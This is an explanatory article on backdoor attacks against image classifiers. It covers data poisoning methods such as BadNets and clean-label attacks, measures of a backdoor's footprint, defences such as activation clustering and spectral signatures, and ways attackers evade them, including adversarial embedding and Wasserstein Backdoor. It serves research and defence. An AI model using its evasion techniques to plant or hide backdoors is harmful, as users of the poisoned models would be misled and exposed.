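# Stealth and attack budget in neural network backdoor attacks

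## What is a backdoor attack, and what does the attacker spend?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs about as well as one trained without the attack, but when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the model returns the answer the attacker wanted. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training these networks is expensive and needs a lot of labelled data, so many users gather images from sources they cannot vouch for, pay a cloud provider to run the training, or download a model someone else has trained. Each of these practices gives an attacker an opportunity to plant a backdoor.

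### Encoder and final layer

A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the image and $a_i$ is the vector of activations at layer $i$. After the last hidden layer, $L$, one more step produces the output:

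$$y = \sigma(w_{L+1} a_L + b_{L+1})$$

The function $\sigma$, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The part of the network that computes $a_L$ is the encoder, and the vector $a_L$ is the hidden representation of the image. The final layer then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in $a_L$ for each class. Its only input is $a_L$, so as long as the final layer stays fixed, a trigger can change the label only by changing the hidden representation.

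In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a layer consists of channels. Each channel is a map of where a feature appears in the image, which the network produces by sliding one small filter across the whole image. Backdoor researchers often call a channel a neuron.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a user sends a network design to an outside trainer and gets the weights back. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the model on images the trainer has never had and reject it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. A dishonest trainer cannot add a trigger detector to the network because the user fixed the design. The trainer must instead fit the backdoor into the weights the design already provides, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

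The attacker adds a small patch, the trigger, to some training images and relabels them as the target class, the label the attacker wants for any input with the trigger. Training then proceeds mostly as usual, and the network learns to treat the patch as a reliable sign of the target class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for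 the model without a backdoor and 87.1% to 90.2% for the three backdoored models, so the backdoor was well hidden, though a careful user might have noticed the drop in accuracy with one of the stickers.

Two numbers summarise such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target label. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

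$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger to the image $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The condition after the bar is easy to drop. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate without it. On ten equally common classes, a faultless classifier with no backdoor at all would then score 10%, simply because a tenth of the images belonged to the target class from the start.

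The attacker needs to alter only a small share of the training data. Gu and colleagues reported that the attack works when triggered images make up 10% of the training set, but they were studying a trainer with full control and did not look hard for the minimum. When Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, about 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the data, were enough. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, used 0.3% on the same dataset and measured a success rate of 100%. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for their model without the backdoor.

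### Dirty labels and clean labels

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which means that the poisoned images have plainly wrong labels, such as a picture of a truck labeled "bird". The wrong label helps the model learn to rely on the patch, because nothing else in the image predicts "bird" and because training puts extra weight on examples that the model gets wrong.

The wrong labels also reveal the attack to anyone who looks at the data. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and sorted the images by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 worst included about 20 poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

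A clean-label attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. Simply adding the trigger to these images works poorly, because the model can classify them by their ordinary features without learning the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues added the trigger to 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack exceeded 50% success on only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the poisoned images slightly, so that a network would find them hard to recognise but a person would still agree with the label. With 75 such images, the attack exceeded 50% success on half of the classes, though the same number of mislabelled images achieves much higher success.

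*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) treats it as a general rule that clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct, need a higher poisoning rate (the share of training examples the attacker has altered or added) and have a lower success rate. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception, a clean-label attack that poisons just 0.05% of the training set. Tajalli and colleagues tested Narcissus at 0.3% on four datasets. Its success rate was about 99% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette, so it does not seem to work well at low poisoning rates on every dataset.

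### Three kinds of access

Poisoning requires only a way to slip images into a training set. Gu and colleagues gave their dishonest trainer much more access, including free choice of training settings and the ability to set weights by hand. In some of the digit experiments, they adjusted the settings to make training converge. Later work mostly uses "BadNets" to mean the poisoned patch alone. An attacker's access determines what else the attack budget can include. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) sorts attacks into those that alter only the training data, those that also interfere with training, and those that modify the model directly.

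An attacker who can only alter the training data cannot control what the victim does with it. Many training pipelines, for instance, flip and crop images at random. Tsipras and colleagues found that this made their clean-label attack essentially useless when the trigger was in a single corner, but that the attack worked again when they copied the trigger into all four corners.

An attacker who controls training avoids that uncertainty and can also change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For example, the attacker can add a penalty when triggered images produce hidden representations unlike those of clean images. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) presents Grond, an attack that also uses control of training but focuses on the weights instead. Grond repeatedly prunes the most suspicious-looking channels during training, which spreads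 the backdoor over neurons throughout the network.

The third attacker edits the weights of a trained model, without poisoning any training data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats this as a threat to anyone who downloads pre-trained models. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) includes a variant that flips selected bits of the weights in a computer's memory. DFBA, an attack that Xu and Koffas describe, uses one neuron in each layer except the output layer to build a path for the trigger.

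An attacker can combine these kinds of access. Gu and colleagues took their poisoned traffic-sign model, found the neurons that fired only for triggered signs, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. They then retrained the last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The edit lowered the retrained model's accuracy on triggered images from 61.6% to 45.1%, making the backdoor more damaging, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.9% to 68.3%.

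### What there is to spend

An attack budget limits what the attacker may use or change. For an attacker who poisons training data, the most obvious measure is the number of altered examples. For one who edits weights, it is the difference from a clean reference model, measured by how many weights changed or how far they moved. Abbasi and colleagues cite one such attack, OneFlip, that needs only one flipped bit.

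Visible change to the input is a separate part of the attack budget, and the attacker may have to make it both in the training images and when using the backdoor. Tsipras and colleagues replaced the black-and-white corner pattern with a faint version that shifted pixel values by as little as 16 on a scale of 255. The fainter triggers no longer worked with 75 poisoned images but did with 300, so a less visible trigger required more poisoned images. The trigger need not be equally visible at both stages. In models trained on the faint pattern, wherever that pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the full-strength pattern at test time raised success to nearly 100%.

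The attacker's knowledge is harder to quantify. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data and the model's design, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Earlier clean-label attacks relied on knowing the entire training set, whereas Narcissus needs only representative examples of the target class. According to Xu and Koffas, several attacks that edit a model's weights need a set of clean images to find the right weights to change, but DFBA, which also edits weights, needs none.

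The attacker also needs computing power. *DBIA* (2021) argues that an older method, the Trojaning Attack, takes too much computation for a model with two billion parameters and 30,000 labels, because it reconstructs an image for every label and then retrains every parameter. DFBA requires no retraining.

### Budget is not stealth

A budget limits what the attacker can do, while stealth depends on what someone who examines the data, the model or its inputs can see. A small budget does not guarantee stealth, as the 100 mislabelled images among 50,000 showed. Wrong labels can reveal the attack to a company that collects its own training data and can check it, but not to a user who downloads a finished model and never sees the poisoned images.

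Tajalli and colleagues also distinguish true stealth, the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a clean one by any relevant inspection, from a footprint, a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour in a particular place. True stealth is impossible to observe because no list of tests is ever complete. To look for a footprint, an inspector can compare an image with its triggered version, check whether triggered images form a separate group among the hidden representations, or search the network's weights and channels for a few that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually powerful.

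In measurements by Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, attacks that changed less of the model left more to find. Trigger-activated change is how much a channel's output moves when the trigger is added to an input. The channel Lipschitz bound, computed from the weights alone, is an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify changes in its input. The last column is a distance between the hidden representations of clean and triggered images. Larger values mean there is more to find.

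| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Trigger-activated change | Channel Lipschitz bound | Distance between representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | – | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets, 5% poisoned | 94.5 | 100 | 3.90 | 6.59 | 2.01 |
| Grond, 5% poisoned | 94.7 | 92.9 | 2.43 | 3.60 | 1.82 |
| DFBA | 94.3 | 100 | 413 | 17.8 | 15.2 |

DFBA plants its backdoor in one channel per layer, and its trigger-activated change is 170 times that of Grond. The size of the gap depends on the network. On a second design, VGG16, the change was 5.67 for DFBA and 0.61 for Grond. Grond's training changes practically every weight in the network, yet its channel bound is lower than the clean model's. The two attackers also had different resources, since Grond's had poisoned data and control of training, while DFBA's could only edit a finished model. Even so, Grond looks less conspicuous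 than DFBA on all three measures, despite altering far more of the network.

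## Why do triggered inputs usually stand out inside the network?

To fit a training image of a truck that contains the trigger and is labelled "bird", a network has to detect the trigger and give it more weight than the truck's features. Triggered images then get the same label as real birds, but their hidden representations usually form a separate group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this latent separability and confirmed it for a range of poisoning attacks. It is common enough that several defences depend on it, but Qi and colleagues also designed attacks that suppress it.

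### How training pushes triggered images apart

Let $z$ be the hidden representation of a clean image and $\Delta$ the change that the trigger makes to it. Each class has its own row of weights in the final layer. Call the true class's row $w_i$ and the target class's row $w_t$. Ignoring the biases, the network prefers the target class to the true one when

$$(w_t - w_i)\cdot\Delta > (w_i - w_t)\cdot z$$

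The right-hand side is the true class's lead over the target class on the clean image. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) points out that the trigger must cause a larger change when this lead is larger.

This explains why triggered images move across the boundary, but not why they end up apart from the real members of the target class. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs the other features, and only poisoned images carry that signal. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with recognising objects, in which case training would not require it to represent triggered trucks and real birds alike.

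Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, emphasise the features of the original object that remain in a triggered image. A triggered truck still looks like a truck, and the network has learned to distinguish trucks from birds. In one of their experiments with handwritten digits, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their original classes. A shortcut that ignored the object completely would not produce this pattern, so how much the trigger and the object each contribute probably varies from attack to attack.

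The separation comes largely from training. Chen and colleagues tried to sort poisoned from clean digits using the raw pixels and got 58.6% of them right when a tenth of each class was poisoned. Using the hidden representations, they got 99.97% right.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for triggers that already work on unpoisoned models. Sets of images that included these triggers looked no more divided than clean sets, and many clean sets looked more divided. This fits the idea that separation comes from training on the trigger, although the comparison is loose because these triggers were found by search, not designed by an attacker.

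### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues used this separation to find poisoned training data. The user trains a network on the suspect data, then runs the same data through it and records the hidden representations. For each class, the user reduces each image's representation to ten numbers and uses k-means clustering to split the images into two groups. In their experiments, over 99% of poisoned images ended up in a different group from the clean ones.

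K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains any poison, so the user needs another test to tell whether one of them is poisoned. One test is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually split 15 to 85, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 30 to 70. A more reliable but slower test is to retrain the network without one group and see how it classifies the removed images. The retrained network mostly gives clean images the label they already had, but tends to give poisoned images the label of the class they came from.

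Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate. For a point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the points in the other group. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the score is the average of $s_i$ over all points. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. A negative score means that points tend to be nearer to the other group than to their own.

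Chen and colleagues compared ten classes with and without poison. The clean versions had silhouette scores of at most 0.11, and seven of the poisoned versions scored at least 0.15. A varied class of road warning signs scored 0.09 in both versions, yet k-means separated its poisoned images from the clean ones with 100% accuracy. A low silhouette score therefore does not guarantee that poisoned images are hard to find.

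### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which the hidden representations of a class vary unusually widely. For each class, the user subtracts the average representation $\bar z$ and finds the direction $u$ of greatest variation, using a standard matrix method called singular value decomposition. Each image then gets an outlier score:

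$$\tau_i = \big((z_i-\bar z)\cdot u\big)^2$$

The user removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses nearly the same score, without the square.

To see why this works, suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and that the average representations of its poisoned and clean images differ by a vector $d$. The covariance matrix, which describes how the class varies in every direction, is then

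$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,dd^{\top}$$

The last term adds variation only along $d$. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variation points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can reliably tell the two groups apart when

$$\|d\|^2 \ge \frac{6V}{\varepsilon}$$

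where $V$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of a class poisoned, the averages must differ by about 11 standard deviations to meet this condition, but with a third poisoned, about 4 are enough. The method can also succeed with a smaller gap, since Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as one pixel. Adding triggered planes to the bird class raised its largest singular value, which measures the spread in the widest direction, by 35%. Adding triggered cars to the cat class raised that class's value by 85%. The second-largest value rose by only 8% and 16% respectively, so most of the extra variation lay in one direction. After removal and retraining, triggered images fooled the network about as rarely as they fooled one trained on clean data. But the user has to estimate how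 many images could be poisoned, and loses some clean images because the method removes the top scorers from every class.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where hidden representations do not separate well. This may be compatible with plots by Tran and colleagues, in which clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially when compared by the length of their hidden representations but separated clearly along the direction of greatest variation. A method that looks at overall distances could miss that separation.

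Both defences need the poisoned training data, so they are no help to someone who downloads a finished model without it.

### Measures of the footprint

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger and which images are poisoned, so they can directly measure how much those images stand out inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues compute the silhouette score for the known clean and poisoned groups, not for groups found by k-means. They also use a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which keeps similar points together but does not preserve distances. The thresholds that Chen and colleagues suggest therefore do not apply to these scores.

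The silhouette score can also be low when the poisoned images split into subgroups according to their original classes. To check for this, Tajalli and colleagues compare each subgroup with the clean target class. Let $S_t$ and $S_p$ be the average distances of the target images and of the poisoned images from class $p$ to their own centres, and let $M_{t,p}$ be the distance between the two centres. The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) is the average over the original classes of

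$$\frac{S_t+S_p}{M_{t,p}}$$

A higher value means more overlap and so a smaller footprint.

The discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) compares the whole distribution of clean representations with that of triggered ones. A Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The sliced version projects the points onto lines and measures the movement along them, and the discriminant version uses lines that help distinguish the classes.

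Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures the response of individual channels. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define it for channel $k$ of layer $l$ as

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\right\|_2$$

where $D$ is a set of test images, $T$ adds the trigger and $F_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's output. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, instead average the signed differences, so increases on some images can cancel decreases on others.

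Calculating TAC requires the trigger, so a defender can use it to study a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues instead estimate TAC from clean images. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in the hidden representation that would move all the clean images into that class. The poisoned class stands out because its shift is unusually small, and on CIFAR-10 this shift closely matched the true TAC.

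The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Zheng and colleagues bound this constant for each channel by

$$\text{UCLC}_k^{(l)}=\|w_k^{(l)}\|_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|W^{(i)}\|_2$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's own weights and $\|W^{(i)}\|_2$ is the most that layer $i$'s weight matrix can stretch any vector. The activation function in their networks, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance, so it adds no factor of its own. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most channels with an extreme TAC also had an unusually high UCLC. The bound describes the worst possible input, however, so a channel with a high UCLC need not respond to the trigger.

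Tajalli and colleagues combine the two measures in the TAC–UCLC product (TUP). For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divide its TAC by that channel's TAC in a clean model and multiply by its UCLC, then average over the channels. Dividing by the clean model's TAC corrects for triggers that would disturb any network.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Silhouette score, CDBI | Clean images, known poisoned images, activations |
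| DSWD | Clean images, the trigger, activations, weights |
| TAC | Clean images, the trigger, activations |
| UCLC | Weights |
| TUP | Clean images, the trigger, activations, weights, a clean model |

### Do invisible triggers stand out more?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues state that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out even more in the hidden representations than attacks with visible ones. They suspect that a trigger that changes the pixels less needs more influential features to succeed.

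Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues allow a check with four attacks. BadNets uses a visible patch, and Blend mixes a second picture into the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack slightly reduces the number of distinct colour values. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared pixel change was about a quarter as large for WaNet as for BadNets, and about a thirtieth as large for BppAttack. The table gives results for ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned. TAC is the highest value in the last convolutional layer, and UCLC is the highest across all layers.

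| Attack | Attack success (%) | Silhouette | CDBI | DSWD | TAC | UCLC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.507 | 0.574 | 2.01 | 3.90 | 6.59 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 0.473 | 0.738 | 2.05 | 3.05 | 6.49 | 3.68 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 0.382 | 0.641 | 1.83 | 10.7 | 6.33 | 9.30 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 0.500 | 0.640 | 1.91 | 8.50 | 9.42 | 21.0 |

For WaNet, TAC supports the claim but the silhouette score does not. WaNet's TAC is nearly three times that of BadNets, but its silhouette score is the lowest of the four. The score is low partly because WaNet's poisoned images split into subgroups by original class. CDBI accounts for these subgroups and still shows more overlap for WaNet than for BadNets. WaNet's DSWD is also the lowest in the table.

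Even the TAC result needs some caution, because warping alters the whole image and a clean network may also respond strongly to it. WaNet scores well below BadNets on TUP, which corrects for this. But TUP averages over channels, while the TAC figure describes only the most responsive channel, so a strong response in only a few channels could also explain WaNet's lower TUP score.

BppAttack fits the claim better. On CIFAR-10, it has the highest TUP of the four attacks and about the same silhouette score as BadNets. On the other three datasets that Tajalli and colleagues tested, it has the highest silhouette score. Both invisible attacks have a higher TAC than both visible attacks on all four datasets. The claim therefore seems right about how strongly the most responsive channel reacts, but it does not always hold for how far apart the groups lie.

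Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little, because TAC and UCLC typically varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the four attacks with different random seeds. The gap in UCLC between BadNets (6.59) and a clean model (6.09) is within that variation, but the gap in TAC between WaNet and BadNets is much larger. WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across runs, and its footprint was smaller in the runs where the backdoor was weaker.

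Lowering the poisoning rate can reduce some measures and increase others. When Tajalli and colleagues lowered the rate for BadNets from 5% to 0.3%, the silhouette score fell from 0.507 to 0.355, but TAC rose from 3.90 to 8.03 and DSWD from 2.01 to 2.54.

### A signature in the final layer

Poisoning also leaves a mark on the final layer's weights, which Fields and colleagues call a trojan signature. When the network trains on an image with hidden representation $z$, the row of weights for class $i$ changes by

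$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the image has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives class $i$. Training therefore adds the representations of images with label $i$ to that row and subtracts those of all other images. If the attacker puts the trigger on images from every class and labels them all as the target, the target's row also gains features from every class. These features cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the average weight in the target's row should be higher than in the others.

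This may also help explain why Iwahana and colleagues found that a small shift was enough to reach the poisoned class. If the target's row has larger weights, the same increase in activations adds more to the target's score.

Fields and colleagues look for the signature by averaging the weights in each row of the final layer, then dividing the gap between the two highest averages by the gap between the highest and the lowest. A high result suggests that one class is an outlier. The test needs only these weights, without any images or the trigger.

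They tried it on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, a public collection for testing backdoor detectors. For triggers made of small coloured shapes, the test missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The results for photo-filter triggers are less clear. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2%, but one of its tables gives 16.3%.

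The target class doesn't seem to stand out just because poisoning adds images to it. Fields and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, once targeting a class with 210 training images and once targeting a class with 2,250. The target class was a clear outlier in both cases.

The signature tended to be stronger when more of the training data was poisoned, with a correlation of 0.27 for the coloured shapes and 0.51 for the filters. But the explanation depends on poisoned images coming from every class. In a clean-label attack they all come from the target class, so it gives no reason to expect a signature.

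## How can an attack keep hidden representations close to clean ones, and why does it change so many weights?

To hide a backdoor from checks of the hidden representations, an attacker must place triggered images near other clean images in that space, usually those of the target class. Some attackers do this with a penalty during training, others by choosing the poisoned data carefully. A triggered image can't keep the representation of its own clean version, because the final layer would then give both the same label. Training changes nearly every weight in the network, though much of that change has nothing to do with hiding the backdoor.

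### How far must a triggered image move?

Let $z$ be the hidden representation of a clean image from class $s$, and $z'$ that of the same image with the trigger. The clean margin $m$ is the true class's lead over the target class $t$, this time with the biases $b$ included:

$$m=(w_s-w_t)\cdot z+b_s-b_t$$

The trigger has to cancel this lead, so

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot(z'-z)\ge m$$

The dot product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths, which gives a minimum distance:

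$$\|z'-z\|\ge\frac{m}{\|w_t-w_s\|}$$

If the margin is 8 and the length of $w_t-w_s$ is 2, the representation must move at least $8/2=4$ units to reach the boundary between the two classes. Four units are enough only if it moves straight towards the target class. There may be few clean images near the boundary, so a triggered image there could still stand out. If real members of the target class lead class $s$ by 8, a triggered image must move at least $(8+8)/2=8$ units to have the same lead.

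An attacker who controls training could halve every hidden representation and double the final layer's weights. The predictions would stay the same, and the minimum distance would fall from 4 to 2. But the distances between clean images would also halve, so triggered images would stand out from the clean ones just as much as before.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare the hidden representations of images that share a label, so to evade them, poisoned images must have representations similar to those of clean images in the target class. A more ambitious attack matches the distribution of representations across all clean inputs. The trigger may then change every image's representation, as long as the triggered images as a group are distributed like the clean ones.

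Whether the representations of triggered images can fully match those of clean images depends on the labels the attacker wants. In an all-to-all attack, triggered images from each class get the label of the next class, so they can take the place of that class's clean images. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image should get the same label. If there are ten equally common classes, a successful attack puts nearly all triggered images on the target class's side of the decision boundary, but only about a tenth of clean images are there. The two distributions therefore cannot match, even if triggered images are indistinguishable from clean images of the target class.

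### Adversarial embedding

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, consider an attacker who controls training. Besides the classifier, the attacker trains a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell from the hidden representation $H(x)$ whether an image contains the trigger. The classifier then minimises

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)-\lambda\,\mathcal L_D(D(H(x)),B(x))$$

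Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal L_D$ is the discriminator's loss, and $B(x)$ is 1 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones. The discriminator learns to make $\mathcal L_D$ small, while the minus sign trains the encoder to make it large. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal L_D$ relative to $\mathcal L$.

Tan and Shokri poisoned 5% of the training images with a white square and compared networks trained with and without the discriminator. They tested DenseNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Without the discriminator, filtering with spectral signatures left 0.6% to 2.4% of the poisoned images in the training data. With the discriminator, it left 46.9% to 68.5%, and networks retrained on the filtered data still had attack success rates of 89.9% to 97.3%.

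On CIFAR-10, the defence removed about 46.5% of the target class, so removing images at random would have left about 53.5% of the poisoned ones. The defence left 46.9% for VGG and 63.0% for DenseNet, so its outlier scores were of little use. On traffic signs, it removed 69% of the class. Random removal would have left 31% of the poisoned images, but 54.4% and 68.5% remained, so the clean images tended to have higher outlier scores than the poisoned ones.

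The discriminator protects the backdoor only if the defender inspects the attacker's network. In the runs without the discriminator, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones as usual, and both filtering defences worked almost perfectly. A user who has the training data could therefore train a fresh network on it and use that network to find the poisoned images.

Tan and Shokri also tested a defence that removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. They gave the defender the exact trigger, which a real defender would have to reconstruct. The attacker can evade this defence by applying the rescaling described above to the backdoor neurons only, shrinking their activations by a very large factor while training the network to keep its predictions. The difference between clean and triggered activations shrinks by the same factor, and later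 weights have to compensate. In a DenseNet trained on traffic signs, pruning had removed the original backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. After the rescaling, pruning removed ordinary neurons first, and accuracy collapsed while the backdoor survived.

The general method with the discriminator also made the backdoor hard to prune without losing clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, pruning that fully removed the backdoor reduced clean accuracy to 20%, where guessing would give 10%. But evading pruning took 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to evade the two filtering defences.

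### Wasserstein Backdoor

Adversarial embedding keeps the trigger fixed and trains the encoder to hide it. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) introduced Wasserstein Backdoor, which also learns the trigger. A generator network adds faint noise to each image, within a limit on how much any pixel can change. The generator learns to make the classifier label triggered images as the target class while keeping their hidden representations close to those of clean images. The penalty on the distance between representations applies only to the generator, and the classifier trains only to give clean images their correct labels and triggered images the attacker's labels.

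The penalty is the DSWD, which Tajalli and colleagues later used to measure footprints. Along each line, the distance between two equally large sets of points is easy to calculate: sort each set, pair the points in order and measure the gaps. Other sliced distances typically need thousands of random lines, but Doan and colleagues use one line per class, which follows that class's row of weights in the final layer:

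$$R=\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}W\big(F_{\text{clean}}^{c},F_{\text{triggered}}^{c}\big)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $F^c$ contains the projections onto the line for class $c$, and $W$ is the distance along that line.

For CIFAR-10, the method compares 512-dimensional representations along only ten lines. If the representations of clean and triggered images differed only in a direction perpendicular to all ten, the measured distance would be zero. Such a difference wouldn't affect the label, but a clustering method could find it.

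The projections are also closely related to the class scores. In an all-to-one attack, the generator must raise the target class's score on triggered images, while the penalty discourages a difference in that score between triggered and clean images. The penalty therefore cannot reach zero if the attack succeeds and the comparison includes clean images from every class.

Doan and colleagues alternate between training the generator and the classifier. On datasets harder than MNIST, this alone left clean accuracy too low, so they later freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier. Their all-to-one attacks had success rates of about 99% on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94%, the same as for two other attacks with nearly invisible triggers. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden representations, clean and triggered images mixed when the penalty was used but formed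 clearly separate groups when it was omitted.

The adjusted Rand index measures how well activation clustering separates clean images from poisoned ones. It is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary backdoor | Adversarial embedding | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
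| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

Wasserstein Backdoor has the lowest score in every row, but the table does not show whether its penalty is better than a discriminator, because the triggers differ. Tan and Shokri reported the figures for the first two attacks using a white square, whereas Wasserstein Backdoor uses learned noise. Adversarial embedding left a good deal of separation in one case, with a score of 0.642 for VGG on traffic signs. Even there, after the defence removed the more heavily poisoned group, the retrained network still had a 74.3% attack success rate. This does not prove that the hidden representations overlapped, since a backdoor can survive when only a few poisoned images remain.

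Wasserstein Backdoor did less well in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that redirect images from only one class. They measured the distance between a backdoored model's task and a clean model's task, taking into account how unusual the triggered images are and how differently the two models classify them. With 500 poisoned images, Wasserstein Backdoor was closer to the clean task than BadNets, scoring 0.67 against 0.98, but its success rate was 83.4%, compared with almost 100% for BadNets. With 25 poisoned images, success fell to 7.7% for Wasserstein Backdoor and 38.9% for BadNets.

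Tang and colleagues suggest that keeping representations closer to clean ones may make the trigger harder to learn. But they may not have reproduced the original attack exactly. Doan and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which caps the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 trigger at about 0.55. The average in Tang and colleagues' tests was 2.86.

### Triggers that already point towards the target

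Tang and colleagues also designed an attack that combined a smaller distance with a high success rate. With 500 poisoned images, it scored 0.37 on their distance measure and succeeded 99.9% of the time, and with 25 images it succeeded 79.1% of the time. A backdoor can therefore be less detectable without being much weaker, although this distance concerns the whole task and not just the hidden representations.

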